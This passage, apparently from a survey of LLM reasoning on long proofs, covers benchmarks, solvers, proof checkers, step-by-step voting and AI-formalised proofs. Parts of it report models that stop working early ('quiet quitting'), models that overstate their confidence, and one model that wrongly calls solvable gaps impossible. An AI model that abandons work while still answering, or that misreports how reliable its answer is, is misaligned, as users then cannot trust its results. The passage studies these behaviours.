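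Tong and colleagues also warn that they trained the PITA models with supervised fine-tuning, so the models learned to copy fixed traces of an exhaustive search. A model trained with reinforcement learning can develop its own traces and might find a lemma that shortens the proof. The results therefore do not show that R1 or GPT-5 would do better on deep problems without reasoning.

### Stopping before the work is done

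The PITA models often wrote too much, but others write too little. In Apple's puzzles, reasoning traces got shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *RELIC*, on a task where theory shows how the amount of work should grow.

The model receives a grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and has to decide whether the rules can produce a given string. Here is a tiny grammar:

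```
S → A B        C → t43
A → C D        D → t51
B → E F        E → t66
               F → t72
```

The grammar's rules turn S into A B, then into C D E F, and finally into "t43 t51 t66 t72". They can't produce "t51 t43 t66 t72". Like a logic problem, this task requires a search for a chain of rule applications, though it isn't a logic problem itself. The test has 200 grammars with up to several hundred rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

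Petty and colleagues tested eight models in April and May 2025 on a task where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 70%, GPT-4.1 mini 63%, o4-mini 59% and GPT-4.1 54%. All eight scored close to 50% on the largest grammars.

With the standard methods, the work grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long needs about eight times as much work. But the models' token use peaked at strings of roughly 4 to 12 symbols, depending on the model, and then fell. Even at the peak, they used only about a tenth of the tokens available to them. Accuracy was falling too, so they had not found a quicker method that worked.

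Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the GPT-4.1 models' traces into attempts to apply the rules and guesses based on superficial features. The share of attempts to apply the rules peaked at about the same string length as token use, then fell quickly. In one trace, the model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that did not appear in the grammar. The string was invalid, so the answer counted as correct.

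Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting" and conclude that o3 and o4-mini must do it too. The evidence for those two is weaker because OpenAI hides their traces, so the conclusion depends on token counts alone. It is also unclear whether stopping early causes the failures. A model may stop because it has already lost track and has nothing useful left to write, and the test did not force any model to continue.

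Petty and colleagues trained two small Gemma 3 models on the task and found no significant improvement. The training examples contained only the grammar, the string and the answer, so the models never saw a derivation. When Xia and colleagues trained Llama 8B on complete proofs, it did learn to write Hilbert proofs. Petty and colleagues suggest training on full derivations next.

In *When Reasoning Collapses*, Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that ask for a direct answer with prompts that ask for reasoning first. They tested five models on ProofWriter and on CLUTRR, a set of family stories from which the model has to work out how two people are related. Asking for reasoning helped slightly on shallow problems, but the benefit shrank and often reversed as depth increased. On ProofWriter, GPT-5 scored 90% at depth 4 when asked for a direct answer, but asking it to reason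 first lowered its score at depths above 2.

This is hard to reconcile with reasoning models' near-perfect scores on ProLong's shallow problems. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 can reason before it answers, regardless of what the prompt asks for. The comparison may then be between two ways of prompting a reasoning model rather than between reasoning and no reasoning.

### The best length for a reasoning trace

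Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When More is Less* that a reasoning trace can be too long or too short, and that each combination of model and problem has a best length in between. Their simplest experiment uses addition. A model can work out 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 in six steps of one addition each, or in two steps of three additions each. Fewer steps mean fewer chances to make a mistake, but each step is harder.

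The table shows the accuracy of a small GPT-2 network, trained to add up sums in steps of various sizes, on sums with 24 additions. The last column shows the per-step accuracy this implies if errors are independent.

| Steps | Whole sum right | Implied per-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 95% | 99.1% |
| 8 | 94% | 99.2% |
| 12 | 89% | 99.0% |
| 24 | 68% | 98.4% |

Smaller steps were no more reliable than larger ones, so splitting the sum further only added opportunities for error. One reason may be that the network copies all the remaining numbers at every step. When Wu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the network shifted towards using five steps. They call this tendency towards shorter reasoning a simplicity bias.

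The best length rose with the difficulty of the sum and fell with the size of the network. Larger models showed a similar pattern on competition maths, where the best length was 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion. For the 72B model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. The true gap is probably smaller, because Wu and colleagues chose the best length after seeing which solutions were correct.

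Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, also found that when a model answers the same maths question several times, the shortest trace is correct more often than a random one, by 2 to 16 points on average, and the longest is correct less often, by 5 to 19 points. Length may be a symptom of failure here rather than its cause, because a model that is stuck keeps writing. However, according to *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), a model solves a given question only if its trace is longer than a certain minimum.

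Formal proofs are less flexible in length. Every use of modus ponens in a Hilbert proof needs its own line, so a model can't combine five lines into one larger step. It can only vary the length of the reasoning trace before the proof.

### What the learned and architectural explanations predict

*The Deterministic Horizon* presents Wu and colleagues' account as the main rival to its own architectural explanation and compares their predictions. The table adds results from other studies.

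| Change or measurement | If training sets the limit | If the architecture sets it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on longer traces | Large gains | Little gain beyond the limit | About 3 points for Llama 8B on swap puzzles; large gains on Hilbert proofs, but only 32% at depth 13 |
| Prompts that encourage longer reasoning | Gains, if the model had been stopping too early | Almost no gain | At most 1 point on swap puzzles |
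| Similarity between models' failures | Low, unless their training is similar | High | High on swap puzzles; mostly high in *RELIC* |

According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, the rival account predicts gains of over 30% from training and over 10% from prompts. Neither figure follows from a curve on which accuracy peaks at an intermediate length of reasoning. On such a curve, longer reasoning helps a model that writes too little and harms one that writes too much. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues recommend fitting the length to the model and the problem, not lengthening traces in general. Small gains from training or prompts therefore do not refute their account.

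Training has produced both very small and very large gains. Llama 8B started near zero on Hilbert proofs, and much of its improvement may have come from learning the notation. But Xia and colleagues improved its accuracy further by replacing letters after it had already learned that notation. *The Deterministic Horizon* also reports that T5-Large, an older and much smaller transformer, solved 67% of problems at depth 30, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. The paper credits T5's ability to read its input in both directions. But T5 had been trained on the task and GPT-4o had not, and this difference could explain the result at least as well. None of these studies used reinforcement learning on steadily longer proofs, which would be a more direct test.

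On the swap puzzles, telling GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3-mini and R1 to take as many steps as they needed raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.0 points. Stopping early does not seem to be the main problem there. In a sample of 2,847 failed traces, 21% ended too soon, while 35% mixed up the positions of numbers and 27% applied a swap wrongly. As the puzzles got deeper, a larger share of the arrangements the models wrote down were also wrong. These errors count against the idea that the models merely prefer short answers, but either poor training or the architecture could cause them. The prompt might have more effect on *RELIC*'s grammars, where models seem to stop early, but Petty and colleagues did not try it.

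Similar failures across models are the weakest evidence for an architectural limit. Petty and colleagues compared models on grammars of similar size and found that most agreed on which were hard. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano agreed with each other more than with the rest, and only these two tended to answer "yes" to long strings. All eight models are transformers, so their shared architecture can't explain why these two differ. At least some of the agreement between models comes from a tendency to give the same answer.

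## Getting long proofs right with tools, checkers and smaller pieces

In the second half of 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades or centuries, and computers checked the proofs. Yet in tests published that October, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made mistakes working through ProLong programs that an ordinary Prolog interpreter runs in half a second. This is partly because newer models proved the theorems, but probably more because of how those models worked. They could make any number of mistakes as long as something caught them, whereas a model tested alone has to get a whole chain of steps right in one answer.

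### How the computer-checked proofs came about

Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, according to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents wrote out a simplified version of that proof in Lean, taking 11 days and producing about six billion tokens. People occasionally suggested priorities, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that they wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal.

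The agents shared a graph of theorem statements that showed which theorems depended on which. Work on one statement went roughly like this:

1. An agent added the statement to the graph.
2. Other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which exposed several false statements early.
3. An agent wrote a Lean proof, using other theorems from the graph where it needed them.
4. Once the platform accepted the proof, harder theorems could build on it.

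The finished proof has about 13 million lines, but it consists of 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, so no agent had to write anything near that length without a mistake. Excluding automatically generated text, the pieces average under 20 lines. The best models solved nearly all of ProofGrid's easier problems, which have proofs of about that length, although a line of Lean is not equivalent to a line of ProofGrid's language.

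Small pieces would not have been enough without checking. If each theorem had had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody had checked them, about 30 of the 29,511 would have been wrong. Organisation mattered too. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to the platform with the shared graph, though this was not a controlled comparison.

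The Fermat agents had a known proof to follow, but agents working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, did not. Mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of agents proved in September that they can.

OpenAI had some groups of agents try to prove that flows always stay smooth and other groups try to prove the opposite. When agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and passed the most useful partial results between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started, having used about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking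 it.

| | A model tested alone | The Fermat project |
|---|---|---|
| A failed attempt | Counts as a wrong answer | Costs time and tokens |
| What the model writes in one go | The whole proof, path or verdict | One theorem |
| Record of progress | The model's own reasoning trace | A shared graph of proved theorems |
| Effect of a wrong step | Usually spoils the answer | Lean rejects the proof, and an agent tries again |
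| Output | Up to 64,000 tokens per answer in Apple's tests | About 200,000 tokens per theorem |

Published theorems are also selected successes. OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium Prize problem, and the announcement covers the one they solved. In August, OpenAI had released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results whose proofs its staff helped to formalise. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per result but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success (Willison, 2026). For some problems in an earlier exercise called First Proof, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people. A model can therefore have a famous success and still have a low success rate on single attempts, which is what an accuracy curve measures.

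Some of the famous results are also weak evidence about long proofs. The mathematician Timothy Gowers noted in August that almost all of the best-known problems AI had solved by then were settled by counterexamples, though he warned that this would soon be out of date (Gowers (2026), *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*). A counterexample can be short. The Fermat proof is better evidence because nobody knows a short proof of that theorem.

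### The arithmetic of voting and checking

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no problem correctly in 67% of its attempts, and its attempts fail independently. One option is to make three attempts and take the majority answer. All three are right with probability 0.67³, or 30.1%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.67² × 0.33, or 44.4%. The majority is therefore right 74.5% of the time.

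If each attempt is a proof and a checker accepts only correct proofs, one correct proof among the three is enough. All three fail with probability 0.33³, or 3.6%, so the model delivers a correct proof 96.4% of the time.

| One attempt | Majority of three | Three attempts and a checker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 27% |
| 40% | 35% | 78% |
| 67% | 74.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

Voting across attempts lowers a model's accuracy if it is right less than half the time, while a proof checker helps at any success rate above zero. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 50 independent attempts and a checker yield a correct proof 99.5% of the time. A model that is unreliable on its own can therefore prove hard theorems as part of a larger system.

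Real attempts are not independent, because the same model tends to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, three attempts at a problem always succeed or fail together, and both methods fall back to 67%. More realistically, suppose the model can never solve a fifth of the problems and is right 84% of the time on the rest, which again averages 67%. The majority vote is then right 74.3% of the time, almost the same as before, but the success rate with a checker drops from 96.4% to 79.7%. Further attempts can't raise either method above 80%.

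The two methods still fail in different ways. When every attempt contains the same error, a vote returns a wrong answer with full agreement. A checker rejects all the proofs, which leaves the user without a proof but aware that the problem is unsolved.

### Translating the problem for a solver

A model can also leave the deduction to a conventional program. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, compared this approach with ordinary written reasoning. The version with a solver works in four steps:

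1. The model translates the English text into logical formulas.
2. A fixed program converts the formulas into the solver's input format.
3. The solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether its opposite does, or whether neither does.
4. If the formulas are malformed, the system picks one of the possible answers at random.

The model had only one attempt at the translation. On established tests with up to five steps, the solver made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 or DeepSeek's reasoning model, because all four already scored near the maximum without it. A few years earlier, similar systems had raised GPT-4's score on ProofWriter by 12 to 26 points. The solver's advantage now appears only on deeper problems, which Wang and colleagues generated themselves.

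| Inference steps | Written reasoning | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

The study's headline figures are the shares of starting accuracy kept at 14 to 17 steps, which were 76.7% for the solver version and 62.2% for written reasoning. The solver version's actual accuracy fell from 96.0% to 73.7%.

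Accuracy falls even with a solver, which is surprising because the solver makes no errors of logic. The results at 14 to 17 steps, broken down by correct answer, help explain the drop.

| Correct answer | Written reasoning | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| True | 43% | 58% |
| False | 29% | 56% |
| Uncertain | 94% | 98% |

This resembles the drift towards "unprovable" in ProLong. On the problems that have a definite answer, accuracy is only about 36% without the solver and 57% with it. A solver answers "uncertain" whenever the formulas it receives leave a gap, and a longer problem gives the model more chances to create one. Wang and colleagues found that a common translation error is to define the same property twice. An invented example shows the effect:

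```
Text:          If Mason bakes, he sells cakes.
               Anyone who sells cakes has customers.

Translation:   bakes(mason)    ==>  sells_cakes(mason)
               cake_seller(x)  ==>  has_customers(x)
```

The solver treats `sells_cakes` and `cake_seller` as unrelated names, so it can't conclude that Mason has customers even if he bakes. This kind of mistake makes the solver miss a proof, but others lead it to prove something false. If a model translates "only members may borrow" as "if someone is a member, they may borrow", the solver will use valid steps to reach the false conclusion that a banned member may borrow from the library.

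Using a solver can lower accuracy when the model is bad at translating problems into formulas. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% on ProofWriter with written reasoning but 45.0% with a solver. The two smallest versions of DeepSeek's R1 rarely produced usable formulas because they kept trying to solve the problems in plain English. Qwen3-32B, however, improved from 90% to 95% with a solver.

The results for deep problems are probably close to the best case for a solver. Wang and colleagues generated the problems from logical formulas and then turned them into English, so each one can be translated cleanly back into logic, and they describe the measured advantage as an upper bound. But they allowed no second attempts, and a system that showed the model its malformed formulas and asked for corrections would probably do better.

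*The Deterministic Horizon* reports a much larger gain from a tool. The twelve models it tested scored between 17% and 42% on number-swapping puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, and between 76% and 94% when they had access to a search program that solves such puzzles exactly.

| Model | Alone | With the search program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 90% |
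| DeepSeek R1 | 40% | 93% |
| o3-mini | 42% | 94% |

The gain is larger than in the study by Wang and colleagues partly because there is much less to translate. The puzzle is already a list of numbers and the program solves it, so the comparison mostly measures whether a model can pass on a list and copy back the answer. Models still failed at this 6% to 24% of the time, through errors in formatting, reading and copying, and smaller models made more of these errors. Accuracy with the tool also fell from 94% on the easiest puzzles to 82% on the deepest. A tool that makes mistakes would help less, but the paper did not test one.

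### Splitting a proof into lemmas

A solver is useful only for problems it can finish in a reasonable time, which rules out much of mathematics. HILBERT (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025), a system for proving theorems in Lean, instead divides a hard theorem into easier ones. (It is unrelated to Hilbert's proof systems.) It combines a general reasoning model, a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs, a search engine for known theorems, and Lean itself as the checker.

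One of its problems comes from a school competition. If 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/*n* is a whole number, prove that *n* is 42. HILBERT's proof rests on these lemmas:

- The sum equals (41*n* + 42) / 42*n*.
- Since the sum is a whole number, 42*n* divides 41*n* + 42.
- If 41*n* + 42 = *k* × 42*n*, then *k* must be 1, because the right-hand side is too big for any larger *k*.

With *k* = 1, the equation becomes 41*n* + 42 = 42*n*, so *n* is 42. Each lemma is easy, but DeepSeek's largest proof-writing model had failed to prove the whole theorem in more than 8,000 attempts.

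HILBERT goes through the following steps:

1. The proof-writing model makes four attempts at the theorem. If Lean accepts one, the work is done.
2. Otherwise the reasoning model writes a proof in ordinary language, then a Lean outline in which each lemma has a placeholder instead of a proof.
3. Lean checks that the theorem would follow if all the lemmas were true.
4. The proof-writing model makes four attempts at each lemma.
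5. If they all fail, the reasoning model judges whether the lemma is true. A false lemma sends the system back to the outline.
6. The reasoning model then tries to write a short proof, using Lean's error messages to correct it. It gives up on a faulty proof once it exceeds 30 lines.
7. Any lemma that still has no proof goes through the same process as a theorem of its own, down to five levels.

Step 3 matters because it separates errors in the outline from errors in the proofs of individual lemmas. If Lean accepts the outline, later errors can't invalidate the overall argument. The system only has to fill the gaps, and it can discard a bad proof of one lemma without changing the others.

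Suppose a proof has 100 lemmas and a model proves each correctly 90% of the time. If the model writes the whole proof in one go, the chance that it is all correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If a checker tests each lemma separately and the model repeats only those that fail, the model needs about 111 attempts in total, each at a single lemma. This assumes that someone has already found the right lemmas and that the model can prove each of them some of the time.

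HILBERT, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoning model, solved 462 of 660 problems from the Putnam, a hard competition for university students. Its proof-writing model had solved 86 of 644 by itself. HILBERT's proofs averaged 1,454 lines of Lean, and the longest had 15,306. As in the Fermat project, that total combines many separate pieces, so it does not mean that a model can write 15,000 correct lines in a row.

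These results took a lot of computation. Varambally and colleagues retried problems many times for the main result, and a run with one attempt per problem solved 56%. Successful Putnam proofs in that configuration needed an average of about 5,350 model calls. The median was 817, so a few very hard problems account for much of the total.

Finding the lemmas remains the difficult part for weaker models, and a checker can help only by rejecting bad outlines. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reasoning model, HILBERT solved only 88 of the 660 problems, and 87% of its failures came before it had a usable outline. With Gemini, the largest share of failures (45%) came later, when the system could not prove a lemma in its outline.

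### Voting on every step

Some tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi, have no proof checker but divide naturally into very small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used this puzzle to test how many steps a model can get right with voting. They solved it with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In Apple's tests, reasoning models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks.

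By the constant-error formula, a model working alone would need a per-step accuracy of about 99.99993% to have an even chance of finishing. Meyerson and colleagues had no model that accurate, so their system prompts the model several times for each move and accepts a move only when it leads every alternative by three votes. Each new move starts with a fresh request, so the model never has to process a long history.

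If a share *q* of the votes for a move are wrong, and all the wrong votes agree, the wrong move wins with a probability of

*q*³ / (*q*³ + (1 − *q*)³)

The table applies this formula to all 1,048,575 moves, assuming that the votes are independent.

| Wrong votes | Expected wrong moves without voting | Expected wrong moves with voting | Chance of a perfect solution with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52,429 | 153 | Almost zero |
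| 1% | 10,486 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 0.2% | 2,097 | 0.008 | 99% |

Raising the required lead cuts errors further with little extra computation. When 1% of votes are wrong, requiring a lead of four instead of three makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely. But voting multiplies the number of requests for the whole task, because a lead of three needs at least three votes per move, or more than 3.1 million requests in total. The first three votes settled most moves, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially, so the extra rounds added very few requests.

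A few moves needed noticeably more votes to settle than the rest. Such long votes should be rarer if errors were fully independent, so Meyerson and colleagues treat them as a sign that the model is prone to err at certain positions. Voting can reinforce these shared errors. If 60% of the votes at some position favour the same wrong move, that move wins 77% of the time, and one such position in a million is enough to ruin the solution. To reduce the risk, the system discards answers with warning signs, such as excessive length or the wrong format, before it counts the votes.

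The method also depends on knowing in advance how to divide the task. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives each move from the current position, so each request can be small and self-contained. Proofs seldom have such a rule, because choosing the next lemma is usually the hard part. Voting is also awkward for proofs, since two correct proofs of the same lemma may have no lines in common. Where a proof checker exists, its acceptance of one proof is stronger evidence of correctness than any number of matching votes.

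### Errors that a proof checker lets through

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises. It doesn't check whether the conclusion is the one people wanted, so if the formal statement is wrong, it can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim, just as a solver can correctly solve a mistranslated problem. The risk is greatest when nobody can read the whole proof.

The clearest case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof consisting of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no conventional paper. The next day, the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof (Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof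 Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four tests for AI-written Lean proofs only eight days before the release. The Chinese technology outlet behind 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) explains how the community applied them:

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | The proof uses the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts had examined many times |
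| Part of the code does not work | Dozens of people compiled all of it and obtained identical proof files |
| Something in the 17 million lines changes a definition or adds an axiom | Volunteers restated the hypothesis in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that the proof matches it |
| Lean itself has a bug | Several independently written checkers examined the exported proof |

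The hard part was finding the proof. Checking it was quick, even though the exported file was 61.6 gigabytes. One checker, nanoda, accepted it in under 28 minutes, and another took just over three minutes.

Lean itself can have bugs. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Lean 4.33.1 accepted a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Running a second checker with separately written code guards against such bugs because both checkers would have to make the same mistake, which is also why independent attempts help a model. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of the same theorem had also passed one such checker, nanoda.

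## Deciding when to rely on a model for exact symbolic work

Setting up a solver or a proof checker takes effort, and the effort is worthwhile only if the model is not reliable enough without one. Someone who wants a model to apply a set of rules, check compliance with a policy or verify a proof can find out in four steps:

1. Estimate how many inference steps a typical case needs, and how many the longest cases need.
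2. Measure the model's accuracy on one's own cases of those lengths.
3. Look through the answers for signs that the model did not do the work.
4. Compare the cost of the remaining errors with the cost of checking, then use the model alone, use it with an outside check, or do without it.

### Counting the steps

Al-Negheimish and colleagues give the example of deciding whether Alice may use the HR portal under a small access policy. An employee may use a system if they are approved for it and have completed security training. Approval requires the system to be authorised and the employee to be verified. Verification requires a background check, which requires a confirmed identity. According to the records, the HR portal is authorised, Alice has completed the training, and her identity is confirmed.

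She may, and the proof takes four rule applications. The models in ProLong were nearly perfect on problems of this size.

Real policies are longer. Suppose a company's policy also covers contractors, regions and types of data, so that a typical request takes 40 rule applications. If the model applies each rule correctly 99% of the time, then by the constant-error formula it gets 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of requests right. To get 99% of requests right, it must apply each rule correctly about 99.975% of the time, which is about one error in 4,000 rule applications instead of one in 100.

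The count of proof steps has to cover every branch, not just the longest chain. It also has to include checking for exceptions, because a rule with an exception applies only after the exception has been ruled out. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested how well models apply a written policy given in the prompt. Nearly all did worse once the policy contained exceptions and conditions, and the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged only 54.2% on the main measure.

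### How often hard cases arise

Long cases matter less if they are rare. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the lookahead between pairs of points in large real-world networks, including ConceptNet (a collection of common-sense facts), a graph of Wikidata, a network of academic citations and 24 smaller collections. Most pairs were easy. Path finding started to fail at a lookahead of 100, and 99% of pairs in the Wikidata graph and the smaller collections were at or below that level.

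These figures describe random pairs of points, not the questions people ask. Some reasonable-sounding questions take a great many steps. Rameshkumar and colleagues estimate that counting the asteroids between one of Jupiter's Trojan asteroids and asteroid 4239 Goodman would take 177 steps in a version of Wikidata. The networks are also far too big to fit in a prompt, so a model would first have to find the relevant part.

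Mathematical proofs look much harder in the same survey. The models started to fail at proof planning at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. In NaturalProofs, 16 is the 50th percentile and 32 is the 75th, so by this measure half of the proofs are at or beyond the point where failure starts.

Rameshkumar and colleagues used the number of lines in each NaturalProofs proof as a substitute for lookahead, which they did not measure directly. They reasoned that a prover can make infinitely many deductions at almost any point, so some wrong branch is always at least as long as the proof. That argument applies to a prover that searches blindly. In a routine 30-line calculation, each line may make the next one obvious, much as in an unbranched chain, where the lookahead stays at 1. A five-line proof can depend on an idea that is very hard to find. Lines also vary in how many inferences they contain. The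 survey therefore shows that many real proofs are long, but not that half of them are too hard for the models.

### Measuring accuracy on one's own cases

For the access policy, a good test set would be past requests with known decisions, grouped by the number of rule applications they need. The tester can copy each approved request and change one fact so that the right answer becomes "no", as ProLong's generator does. "Yes" and "no" cases need separate scores because models tend to answer "unprovable" on long problems, and wrongly locking out an employee has different consequences from letting in someone who should not have access.

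If the model gets 60 out of 60 cases right at a given length, its true accuracy is probably at least 95%. Showing that it is at least 99% takes about 300 cases without an error.

The score should count whole cases, because scores for single steps look much better. In one part of ProofGrid, models had to name the equations that justified each step in 200 proofs of about 20 steps each. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 97% of the steps but got every step right in only 70% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 scored 99% on steps and 94% on proofs.

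Checking that the model found the right rules is also not enough. In *RuleWeaver* (2026), a test of reasoning about scenarios governed by written rules, models often failed even when they had retrieved every relevant rule. Of these cases, 74.9% had errors in combining steps and 65.6% had errors in applying a rule that the model had cited.

If accuracy is too low, splitting the task into smaller questions may help. *SafePyramid* reports that GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one of OpenAI's open models for policy checking, improved from 23.6% to 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time instead of the whole policy. The strongest general models gained less.

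### Signs that the model did not do the work

Output that stops growing as cases get longer is one warning sign. On ProLong, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth. At depth 22, the Prolog interpreter's record of a successful proof had a median of 16,812 entries. Each entry takes more than one or two tokens to write, so the models cannot have written anything close to a full derivation.

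Unusually long answers can also be a sign of error. On ProofGrid's circuit problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that the median length of all of a model's proofs was on average about 1.5 times the median length of its correct ones, and more than twice for Grok-3 and o3-mini. The two medians were almost equal for GPT-5.2, so length is little help in detecting that model's errors.

The most useful check is to compare the facts and rules in the answer with the source, since models invent facts and overlook real ones. In some of DeepRD's path-finding settings, more than half of the answers contained at least one invented link, though the reasoning models invented far fewer. If every rule and fact in the prompt is numbered and the model has to cite those numbers, a simple program can catch the inventions. A text search can show whether a supposedly missing fact is in the source.

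### Why the model's own assurance is weak evidence

One possible check is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested something close to this with proofs that nine leading models had written for PL3-PW, the task with pigeonhole and colouring problems. From each proof that contained a logical error, they took one faulty step and separately asked the same model whether the conclusion followed. In one such step, Gemini 3.1 Pro had derived A4 from A4 ⇒ A10 and A10, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

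The models rejected all of these steps and gave correct counterexamples. They rated the errors as easy to spot, with average ratings between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5. In long proofs, models evidently make errors that they recognise immediately when shown the step on its own.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou turn this into a score, the Epistemic Stability Index (ESI). If *f* is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model itself rejects, then

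ESI = 1 − ln(1 + 5*f*) / ln 6

A model that never contradicts itself scores 1, and a model that contradicts itself in every proof scores 0. Because of the logarithm, the first few contradictions lower the score more than later ones do.

| Model | Self-contradictory proofs, out of 300 | Share | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
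| Grok-4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |

GPT-5.2 contradicts its own judgement in 19% of its proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the chance at nearly 40% because they read the ESI as a probability, which is wrong because its formula contains a logarithm. A high ESI also does not show that a model is reliable. o3 solved only 22% of the problems, yet its ESI is fairly high, partly because it often returned an empty proof, which contains no steps to contradict.

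The finding suggests an easy way to check a model's proof by showing the model each step alone, in a new conversation. But the experiment covered only faulty steps, so it didn't measure how often a model would reject a sound one. If a model rejected 1% of sound steps, it would raise at least one false alarm in about a third of correct 40-step proofs.

Most models' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether their answers are correct. In another ProofGrid task, models had to restore missing steps in 200 equational proofs, with a median gap of 11.5 steps, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Arkoudas and Batzoglou converted these ratings to probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% and compared them with each model's actual success rate. On average, the two differed by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and more than 20 for every other model. Most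 models were overconfident, and the error was usually largest at the two highest confidence ratings.

DeepSeek-V3 filled only 6% of the gaps correctly. It wrongly said that more than 150 of them were impossible to fill, with a median confidence of 4. In its explanations, it often cited the complexity of the problem, as if difficulty made a solution unlikely to exist.

GPT-5.2 was a partial exception. When it gave its highest confidence rating, its success rate was within one point of 95%, but at another level its confidence was off by 50 points. A user could rely on such ratings only after testing them on similar cases. These results cover models released up to early 2026, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

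### Using a model to verify a proof

Longer proofs may also be harder for a model to check. When Rameshkumar and colleagues planted errors in proofs from the NaturalProofs collection, models found the errors less often as the proofs got longer, although false alarms and flaws in the collection may explain part of the decline.

ProofGrid's results are more encouraging. The proofs in its second proof-checking set have a median length of about 72 steps, and nearly all have at most 150. Once Arkoudas and Batzoglou excluded one family of very long proofs, the accuracy of the 12 best models hardly depended on length. The table shows results on the 53 flawed proofs.

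| Model | Rejected the proof | Also found the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 64% |
| o3 | 75% | 52% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 46% | 17% |

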